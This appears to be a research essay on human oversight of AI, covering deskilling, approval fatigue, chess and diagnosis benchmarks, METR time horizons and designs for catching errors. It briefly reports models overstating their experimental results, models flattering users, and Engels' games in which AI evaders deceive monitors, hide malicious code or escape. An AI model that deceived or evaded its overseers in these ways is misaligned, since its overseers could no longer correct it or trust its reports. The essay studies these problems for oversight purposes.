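Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. They often overruled the AI, since anyone who followed it on the last ten recordings would have got them all wrong. But once the AI became less reliable, they did worse with its advice than people did without it. Only 6 of the 48 participants said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

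Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's advice, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for overseers. Earlier research had suggested that classifying first reduces over-reliance, but in this study it did not improve overall accuracy. On the last ten recordings, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

The answers this group gave before seeing the advice stayed about as accurate throughout, so the participants had not lost any skill. However, their confidence fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with the AI doubted themselves instead of the AI. A physicist interviewed for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) similarly said that they sometimes doubt themselves even when they disagree with the AI.

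Having doctors write down an answer before seeing the AI's advice could still help a hospital, even if it does not help the doctors. On the last ten recordings, every correct first answer contradicted the AI. A hospital that compared first answers with the AI's advice would probably have seen disagreements rise sharply, even though most of the doctors noticed nothing.

A real AI might fail more gradually than the one in the experiment, or only for some patients, and a doctor in practice would also have the patient's history and other test results. The AI always got worse in the same order, so tiredness could explain part of the fall, although the steady accuracy of the first answers makes this less likely.

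### Whether AI makes doctors worse without it

The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, because hospitals record how often doctors find growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors with almost 28 years of experience on average. They worked at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight growths. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

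The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes them more likely. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other objections, including that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of adenomas found per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could have been chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

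Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

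A Norwegian trial looked for a lasting loss and did not find one. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. This is how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across:

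| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. The experienced doctors' figures are precise enough to make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths. But the AI had not helped these doctors, perhaps because they paid it little attention, and people who do not rely on a tool are less likely to lose skill by using it.

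Both studies could be right. When the Polish doctors' unaided results got worse, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is gone, which would mean it came more from changes in attention or habit than from lost skill. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance while they used AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although the doctors' three additional years of experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

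### People who never learn the skill

The better evidence on programmers is about people learning something new. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study in which programmers with access to AI had a weaker grasp of the concepts and were worse at reading code and finding bugs, especially if they used the AI passively. They were not significantly more efficient either. Reading code and finding bugs are the skills a person needs to check an AI's code. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues, who found that AI help made people less persistent and worse at working alone.

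There is less evidence about programmers who were already skilled. As of July 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found only industry usage data and people's own reports. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and describes their skills eroding, based largely on how confident they felt about solving problems and checking AI's answers. But in the heart-sound trial, people lost confidence while their unaided accuracy stayed the same, so a fall in confidence is weak evidence of a fall in skill.

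Employers may be adding to the problem Bainbridge worried about for the next generation. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of the company's hiring as its use of agents has grown. Its hiring managers now give judgement and autonomy more weight relative to technical expertise. If other companies do the same, fewer people will get the early experience that builds such judgement.

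A small loss of expertise might not matter much for directing AI. In a study of coding sessions, Anthropic found that users who knew the field better succeeded more often, but experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. However, expertise may matter more for catching a rare fault in the work than for getting the task done.

### Approving out of habit

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habitual approval among programmers who review AI agents' code for public software projects. They followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the latest tenth of their reviews than in the earliest tenth.

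The reviewers may have been right to approve more, because the agents were improving. Yu and colleagues note that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But better agents would also produce this difference, and better code needs fewer comments. Approvals rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which is stronger evidence of habit because an improved agent would have reached new and experienced reviewers at the same time. Hiding known faults in the code would test this more directly.

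According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to approve each action. The same document describes work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this fatigue by tiring reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

The amount of AI work to check is growing quickly. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now do what the researchers call "meta-work", which includes monitoring groups of agents and building tools to see what they are doing. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,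 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

These figures show that human attention is scarce at one unusual company, which collected the data itself. They do not show that employees are losing skill or missing more faults, since someone who reads a well-chosen tenth of an agent's work might catch most of the important ones. But reviewers who delay the work have a reason to approve it faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of how well the company oversees its agents. These would be more informative if they included the share of known faults that overseers catch.

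### Which remedies work

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off, and to separately track doctors' results with and without it. The Polish study was an accidental test of this idea. The centres switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors still did 47% of the later examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, working without it on some days was not enough to prevent it. Deliberate practice, with feedback on what the doctor missed, might work better.

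Simulators let people practise handling rare faults. Bainbridge reports that simple pictures are enough to teach people to recognise some faults, while fast reactions require a realistic simulator. No simulator can include faults its designers do not know about, so she recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Overseers of AI could practise on old cases with known faults, which would also show whether their skill was declining. It is not yet known whether this would preserve their skill.

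Planted errors test people during their normal work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses one should get a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. This matters less when the overseer's job is to question the AI, and the organisation can reveal each planted error afterwards.

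Asking people for fewer approvals could make oversight safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a person for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times, by which point approval fatigue has set in. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day and 3 are harmful. A tired reviewer who sees all 300 might catch 40% of the harmful ones, or 1.2 a day on average. If a filter picks out 20 actions for review, including 2 of the harmful ones, a fresh reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions they see would catch 1.8 a day on average.

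With these numbers, this works only if the filter finds more than 44% of the harmful actions (0.4 ÷ 0.9). If it found just one of the three, the reviewer would stop 0.9 a day, fewer than by reviewing everything. A filter may meet that threshold for obvious dangers, such as deleting files, even though nobody can reliably predict which of an AI's answers are wrong.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking the work of anyone who has given many approvals in a row, but they tested neither. Rotation should help reviewers stay attentive and avoid approving out of habit. It could also reduce their skill, because they would have less time to learn what a particular agent tends to get wrong.

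### Which advantages wear down

Skill is the advantage most at risk from disuse, though evidence that experts lose it is still limited. Some local knowledge is at risk too. A caretaker who checks a village pump every day knows how it normally sounds. If sensors take over the daily check, he or she will gradually lose that knowledge, much as Bainbridge's operators lost their feel for the plant. But anyone on site can still see whether a valve is new, and neighbours may keep confiding in someone they trust.

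A person's standing to make a decision does not depend on practice. A patient who has followed her doctors' advice for twenty years has the same right to refuse an operation as one who has questioned every prescription.

### Measuring the rate of loss

To find out how fast skill fades, researchers could recruit endoscopists or code reviewers and assign them at random to three groups. One would use AI every day, another would use it but also practise regularly without it, and a third would work without AI. Every few months, all three groups would check recorded cases with known faults, without AI help. Recorded cases would avoid the differences between patients that complicate the colonoscopy studies.

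After two or three years, the researchers would take the AI away from some of its daily users. If their results dropped but recovered within days, the cause was probably attention or habit. If recovery took months of practice, they had probably lost skill. The study should also include beginners, who could fall behind without losing any skill they had.

If people normally find 70% of faults and daily AI use lowers this to 65%, researchers would need about 1,400 judgements in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. That is manageable, since 140 people in each group could judge ten cases each, although researchers would need somewhat more judgements because those by the same person tend to be similar.

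The group without AI would be harder to recruit. Few programmers would agree to give up AI for three years, and hospitals may not want to withhold a tool that could find more growths. The AI would also change during the study, so researchers would need to enrol new participants each year to see whether people lose skill faster with newer systems.

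## How quickly human advantages have been lost

Human skill can stay useful for a while after a machine overtakes it. In chess, people with computers could still beat computers alone more than fifteen years after a machine defeated the world champion. In two early experiments with language models, doctors who used a model did worse at diagnosis than the model alone, so medical diagnosis seems to have had no such period. In software, AI is improving so fast that some human advantages may last only months, though people still do better at research that is hard to grade.

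### Chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. People came to call such teams *centaurs*, and Kasparov argued that a person and a machine together were stronger than either alone.

For some years, a strong chess player working with an ordinary computer could beat a much more powerful computer playing alone. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a 2005 online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, in which the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at directing their machines to the positions worth examining.

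People could improve on chess programs' play because good players knew the programs' weaknesses. Programs calculated a few moves ahead almost perfectly but misjudged some positions whose consequences came later. In a 2004 world championship game, Peter Leko found the flaw in a line of play that his opponent had prepared with a computer. Centaurs, which are teams of people and programs, were still doing well in 2014, when they won 53 games in a tournament and programs playing alone won 42, according to Kevin Kelly's *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (2014), though these totals also depend on how many of each took part.

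In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a day and then played 100 games against the best existing program without losing any. Programs that use neural networks to judge positions, as AlphaZero does, removed much of the weakness that people had been making up for. It is no longer clear that a person adds anything to a leading program in a game at normal speed. People therefore seem to have remained useful for between 17 and a little over 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. It is hard to be more exact because few tournaments allowed both centaurs (people playing with the help of programs) and programs playing alone.

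Correspondence chess may be an exception. Players have days for each move and may use computers, because a ban could not be enforced. If the computer did all the work, the player with the most computing power should win, but some strong players say that they still contribute. They choose which openings the program should study in depth, compare several programs with different weaknesses, and look for plans that take 30 moves to work, which is further ahead than a program normally searches.

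Results from computer-assisted chess give little support to the claim that people still improve on their programs' play. Most games at the top level are draws, and the winner of one recent world championship reportedly won only two games, one after his opponent entered the wrong move and the other after his opponent withdrew. Draws do not prove that people add nothing, since the contributions of two equally skilled players would also cancel out. A better test would match a champion and his programs against a novice who plays only the moves that the same programs recommend on the same hardware. If every game were drawn, the champion's contribution would be too small to affect the result.

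Even if correspondence players contribute, they need days per move. An overseer might have that long to decide whether a company should release a new model, but not to approve each action of an AI agent.

### Medical diagnosis

Ten years ago, doctors were much better at diagnosis than software. *Comparison of Physician and Computer Diagnostic Accuracy* (Semigran, Levine and colleagues, 2016) compared 234 doctors with online symptom checkers, using written descriptions of patients. The doctors listed the right diagnosis first more than twice as often as the symptom checkers did.

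Language models reversed this within about seven years. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model and 20 doctors on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The experiment, first reported in 2023, counted an answer as right if the diagnosis appeared anywhere in a list of ten. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 doctors, half of whom could use GPT-4, up to six cases each and scored their reasoning as well as their final answers.

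In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which doctors and its system MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The figures in the last two rows come from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026):

| Test | Doctors | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases, 2016 | 72% | 34% | – |
| Difficult cases, 2023 | 34% unaided, 44% with a search engine | 59% | 52% |
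| Reasoning score, 2024 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Very hard simulated cases, 2026 | 36% | 83% | – |
| More typical emergency cases, 2026 | 47% | 80% | – |

The tests differ too much to compare across rows. But within both the 2023 and 2024 rows, doctors with AI did better than doctors without it and worse than the AI alone. Doctors could have matched the AI by copying its answers, so those in the tests must often have rejected correct ones. By the time of these experiments, an ordinary doctor could no longer easily improve on the AI's answers.

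The 2026 results leave even less room for a doctor to help. The AI was wrong on 17% of the very hard cases. If the doctors' errors were independent of the AI's, the doctors would be right on 36% of the cases the AI got wrong, or about 6% of all the very hard cases. On 53% of the very hard cases, the AI would be right and the doctors wrong. A doctor who disagreed with the AI would then be wrong almost nine times as often as right. Doctors could probably correct even fewer of the AI's errors than this, because cases that are hard for AI tend to be hard for people.

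The comparison disadvantages the doctors in some ways. They were generalists, and in practice many of the cases would have gone to a specialist. The gap was smaller on emergency cases, at 33 percentage points instead of 47. A doctor at a bedside can notice that a patient is confused or short of breath before asking anything, but in a simulation doctors and AI learn only what they request. The study therefore measures skill at choosing questions and interpreting the answers, but not at observing patients in person.

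### What a time horizon measures

In software, researchers have measured the speed of AI's progress more directly. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR timed experts on a range of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's *time horizon* is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long a model can keep working. A model with a two-hour horizon might need only ten minutes for a task that takes people two hours, and it would fail about half of such tasks.

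METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple version, a model with horizon *h* completes a task that takes people time *t* with probability

*p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*).

A model with a 27-hour horizon would then complete half of the tasks that take people 27 hours and 80% of those that take 6 hours and 45 minutes. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Real curves vary in steepness, but a model with a long horizon can still fail often on much shorter tasks.

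In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Progress was slower from 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled around every seven months (METR 2026).

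These estimates are much less certain for long tasks than for short ones. When METR revised its tests in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the others. That month, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the leading model's horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains why she soon thought this was much too low. The best horizon had been about five hours, and within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about twelve. But the uncertainty range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original forecast, though METR measured it on a harder set of tasks.

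People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed standard of 50% success may make AI look further behind than it is. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, looks for the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR tested. That length was doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. The post estimates that models will match people's reliability at every task length in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. The result depends heavily on how often the people METR tested failed, and someone who gives up on an unfamiliar test might finish the same work in an ordinary job.

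### Research inside AI companies

If AI could do every part of AI research as well as it does METR's tasks, the companies that build it should be progressing much faster. The evidence is mixed on whether they are.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's October 2026 examination of Anthropic, in which METR found that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot easily assess these findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

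Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in the same month. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found that AI had not significantly accelerated the research process as a whole and that people remained involved even though AI was automating parts of it. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

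That 88% does not measure how often people caught mistakes, because steering can mean telling the AI which feature to build next as well as stopping a serious error. To measure human skill, Google would have to let some changes go ahead without further human input and see how many turned out worse.

The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since given AI more credit. In a late November interview, reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This need not contradict the October report. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its usual pace.

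The parts of a job that people still do also limit how much AI can speed up the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. The project now takes 28 hours, 20 of which are human work. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would be only five times faster. So AI's time horizon can grow tenfold in a year while a laboratory speeds up by much less, and the remaining human work becomes a larger share of the total.

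Automation of AI research at OpenAI is uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. Since watching a training run for problems is a kind of oversight, AI may take over some routine checking before it takes over the most difficult engineering.

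AI has done worse at coming up with new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so someone still had to check them against the experiments. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

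This was a demanding comparison because the human method had been successful enough to publish. Most researchers with the same budget and time would probably also have failed to match it. The models' failure to reproduce some of the best human work matters if oversight depends on a few excellent researchers, but it does not show that the average reviewer is ahead of the models.

### Slower progress where answers are hard to check

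In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They also expect how quickly AI affects society to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

The gap probably comes from how companies train their models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works well when a computer can run the code or check the proof. Newsroom America explains that it is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

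Other evidence fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on another measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, but had too little earlier data to be confident of this.

Oversight tasks differ in how easily an AI's performance can be scored. A company can train an AI to find security flaws by planting flaws in code and rewarding the AI for each one it finds, so human reviewers will probably lose their lead at this task quickly. It is much harder to score an AI's judgement of whether a safety test measures the right thing, or whether a proposed experiment is worth the risk, so people may keep an advantage in such judgements for longer.

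They can't be sure of it, though, because people's judgements are hard to grade for the same reasons as AI's. If two senior researchers disagree about whether an experiment is safe, nobody can quickly find out which of them is right, let alone whether an AI would have done better.

### Oversight as the gap grows

An overseer does not have to match the system being overseen, since spotting a flaw can be easier than hiding one. Engels measured how much of a gap AI overseers can tolerate by having language models play four games. In each, one side tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to prevent it. The formula for predicting the winner comes from chess ratings:

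*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*ᵍ)/400)).

Here *p* is the chance that the overseer succeeds, *E*ᵍ is the overseer's rating in the game, and *E*ₕ is the rating of the system trying to evade oversight. The overseer succeeds 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 36% when the other system is 100 points ahead, 24% at 200 points and 9% at 400.

These ratings apply only to a particular game. Engels represents the relationship between a model's general ability and its rating as a line with a flat section at each end. Very weak models play equally badly because they barely understand what to do. Above a certain level, extra ability stops helping, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Between these levels, the rating rises steadily with general ability, but more steeply in some games than in others.

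Oversight is most likely to work in games where ability helps the overseer more than the evader. This was true of a simulated escape from an AI company and of debate, where more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. But when one model hid malicious code in a program and another looked for it, ability helped the attacker more. Stronger attackers won mainly because more of their malicious code worked, and overseers found it no harder to spot.

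Engels calculated a 51.7% success rate for debate at a general gap of 400 points. A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the judge contributed almost nothing at that gap, even though the rate is much higher than those in the other games.

One possible remedy is to oversee in stages, with a trusted AI checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Each gap is smaller, but every stage has to succeed. If each of four stages works 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time. Engels found that extra stages help most where greater capability helps overseers more than evaders. If the evader has the advantage even against an equally capable overseer, a single stage is often best.

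Faster releases of new models make the same failure rate per model more dangerous. If each new model brings a 10% chance that oversight fails permanently, the chance that people are still in control drops below half with the seventh model. That takes three and a half years if companies release a model every six months, and 21 months if they release one every three months.

All the overseers in these games were AI models, and researchers instructed their opponents to deceive them. Human overseers might do better in some respects. Engels notes, for example, that people would often find the hidden code obvious. But a person's skill does not rise with each new AI release. If a person started level with an AI in one of these games and each new model gained 100 points, the person's chance of success would fall from 50% to 9% after four releases, unless better tools or AI assistants made up the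 difference.

### How long a reviewer's lead might last

METR's figures allow a rough estimate for software with checkable results. If the AI's horizon is *h* and doubles every *d* months, the time until it reaches tasks of length *L* is

*d* × log₂(*L* / *h*).

The table gives this time for the recent doubling rate and the older, slower one:

| Length of task compared with AI's present horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
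|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 47 months |

A task ten times as long as the 27-hour horizon would take a person almost seven working weeks. If either rate continued, AI would reach a 50% success rate on such tasks in one to two years.

An organisation would want reliability well above 50% before it stopped using human reviewers. On the simple curve above, a model reaches 99% reliability on a task only when its horizon is 99 times the task's length. That takes more than six further doublings, or about two years at the faster rate. During that time, people could be a useful safeguard if they can find the remaining faults. But checking work usually takes less time than producing it, so AI may become good at checking a task well before it can do the task itself, which would shorten the time that human reviewers stay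 ahead.

Doctors and chess players lost their leads at very different speeds, so neither case gives a reliable figure for software, and no comparable rate exists for judgements that nobody can score. The estimates also cover only skill, not standing or access to information. Both players in chess see the whole board, and METR's tasks come with the information needed to do them, so neither shows how soon an AI will learn what a village caretaker knows.

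## Oversight designs that rely on human advantages

Nobody knows exactly how long people will keep any particular advantage over AI. An organisation can still rely on an advantage for oversight if it will learn soon after the advantage disappears, much as hospitals keep using an antibiotic while testing for resistance to it.

### Four conditions for relying on an advantage

Suppose a hospital wants its radiologists to catch the bleeds that an AI misses on head scans. It can count on them only if four things are true:

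1. The hospital can measure how many missed bleeds they catch.
2. What they notice reaches the decision about the patient. A note that nobody reads until the next morning is too late.
3. They have time to look properly and the power to change the outcome.
4. Something alerts the hospital when they stop catching missed bleeds.

A framework that Gaube and colleagues developed from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, describes in more detail what overseers need. To notice a problem, they must have the relevant information, spot it among everything else and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, expertise, willingness and an intervention that is practical at the time. A radiologist overseeing an AI tool could fail at any of these points. She might not know that the hospital had replaced a scanner, or she might mistake a run of odd results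 for bad luck. She might also see the problem but keep quiet because stopping the tool would leave forty patients waiting.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. The easiest standard to meet is that people can take over when the AI fails. Catching the AI's errors is harder. It is harder still for people and the AI to do better together than either could alone, because people must then also avoid overruling the AI when it is right. A hospital should decide which of these standards it expects people to meet, since a radiologist who could take over during a power cut may still be no use as a second reader.

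The framework also separates oversight of single results from oversight of the whole system and from enforcement of laws and contracts. A radiologist who corrects one report can't see that her colleagues corrected the same mistake six times that week, so the warning that an advantage has lapsed will usually have to come from someone who looks at all the reports. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system, they found that two people could both officially be overseers without either taking responsibility.

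Measuring each reviewer separately may miss part of what makes them good. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professional expertise exists in relationships rather than inside individuals, so oversight depends on how reviewers deal with one another, the AI's developers and the people their decisions affect. An AI that sounds certain may discourage a doctor from asking a colleague for a second opinion. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did. Her argument is theoretical, but a hospital could test it by having some reviewers discuss difficult cases every week and checking whether they catch a larger share of errors than reviewers who work alone.

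### Designs for catching errors

An organisation that relies on people to catch errors needs their judgement before the AI has influenced it. A benefits agency could arrange this as follows:

1. A reviewer gets a claim and every document the AI had, but not the AI's answer.
2. She records her decision, her reason and how sure she is.
3. She then sees the AI's answer and may change her mind, but both of her answers stay on file.
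4. If her first answer differs from the AI's, a second reviewer decides between them without knowing which is which.
5. Each month the agency counts how often she was right and the AI wrong, and how often the reverse was true.

The second reviewer is there because people who disagree with an AI may doubt themselves, as the doctors in the heart-sound experiment seem to have done.

Separate answers also let the agency estimate how many faults everybody missed. Suppose an AI check finds *a* = 60 faults in a batch of claims, a reviewer finds *b* = 30, and *c* = 24 of these are the same. She found 24 of the AI's 60, or 40%. If she catches 40% of all faults, the total is about

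*ab* / *c* = 60 × 30 / 24 = 75.

The human and AI reviewers found 66 faults between them, leaving an estimated 9 or so. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are unrelated, and people tend to miss the faults that an AI misses.

Planted faults directly measure the share of faults that reviewers catch. Someone outside the review team mixes old claims with known faults into the reviewers' ordinary work. The reviewers know this happens but not which claims are planted, and the system stops any planted claim before it leads to a payment or a refusal. Afterwards, the reviewers learn which faults they missed.

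The agency needs many planted faults to detect a decline in its reviewers' catch rate. If the rate fell from 37% to 21%, the agency would need about 120 planted faults before the fall and 120 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change. At ten a week, collecting the second set would take about three months. The agency also needs to update the planted faults regularly with ones discovered through appeals or accidents. Otherwise, it will learn only whether its reviewers can find the kinds of fault it already knew about.

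### A worked example: 10,000 decisions and 200 reviews

Suppose the agency's AI makes 10,000 decisions a month, 1% of them faulty, and the agency can afford to review 200. The number of faults its reviewers find is

reviews × share of reviewed decisions that are faulty × share of those faults that reviewers catch.

If the agency picks the 200 at random, they will contain about 2 of the 100 faults. If it can pick decisions that are ten times as likely to be faulty, they will contain about 20. The catch rates in this table are close to those in Shi and colleagues' study for people without and with an AI's suggestions:

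| How the agency picks 200 decisions | Faults among them | Found at a 37% catch rate | Found at a 21% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| By a rule that raises the fault rate to 10% | 20 | 7.4 | 4.2 |

Choosing the right decisions to review matters more here than the reviewer's ability. A poor reviewer with a well-chosen pile would find 4 faults, compared with 2 for a perfect reviewer with a random pile. But a tenfold increase would be hard for a selection rule to achieve, and an AI's own confidence has been a poor guide to its errors. The agency might do better by picking decisions that two different models disagree on, that involve unusual circumstances, or that have drawn complaints.

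Even with good selection, 80 of the faults are among the 9,800 decisions that nobody reviews. The reviewer may also introduce faults. Of the 200 selected decisions, 20 are faulty, and with a 37% catch rate she corrects about 7 of them. If she wrongly overturns 5% of the 180 sound decisions, she creates 9 new faults. She corrects more faults than she creates only if she overturns fewer than about 4% of the sound decisions. This is another reason to have a second reviewer settle disagreements, though that person's time also comes out of the budget.

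The agency should keep some of its reviews for randomly chosen decisions, because it has no other way to learn about a kind of fault that its selection rule never picks. Random reviews will find few faults. At 50 a month, the agency would review 600 decisions a year, of which about 6 would be faulty, and reviewers would miss some of those.

### Designs for using local knowledge

People with local knowledge often don't work for the organisation that runs the AI, so oversight designs need a way to collect their knowledge. For example, a claimant who knows that the agency has confused her with her sister can correct the record only if the refusal letter lists the facts behind the decision, she has a way to reply, and an official checks her reply against something other than the AI's summary. The official should then look for other claimants with the same problem.

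Complaints reveal only the faults that someone notices and has a reason to report. People will complain if the AI wrongly refuses them, but probably not if it wrongly pays them. So the agency also needs inspections, at places that someone other than the AI picks at random. It could also ask a panel of claimants and carers to read the rules and a sample of anonymised decisions before launch and every few months afterwards. They may notice, for instance, that the form requires a fixed address, which some claimants don't have.

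Pharmacists in Utah have an advantage over the AI systems that the state lets several companies use to renew existing prescriptions. Drug Topics (2026), a trade publication for pharmacists, quotes a critic who points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, while one of these systems cannot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must give pharmacists a direct way to send an AI-generated refill to a doctor. The office also says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to people. Without such a term, a company could benefit from making pharmacists wait on hold, because fewer cases would then reach a doctor.

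If local people's corrections become rarer, the organisation should check whether they have stopped noticing problems or just stopped reporting them.

### Designs for setting values

Written principles let people decide in advance how an AI should act, which takes far less time than approving each action. In her argument with Charlie, Sophie Bridgers proposed a way to write them:

1. Carefully selected and trained people discuss a series of questions about what they want.
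2. An AI turns their answers into a draft set of principles and shows what it would do under them in various situations.
3. The people look for results they dislike, which may reveal a value they forgot to mention or an exception they took for granted.
4. They criticise the draft and the AI revises it. The AI may object if a criticism contradicts something they said earlier.
5. They decide whether the result is acceptable.

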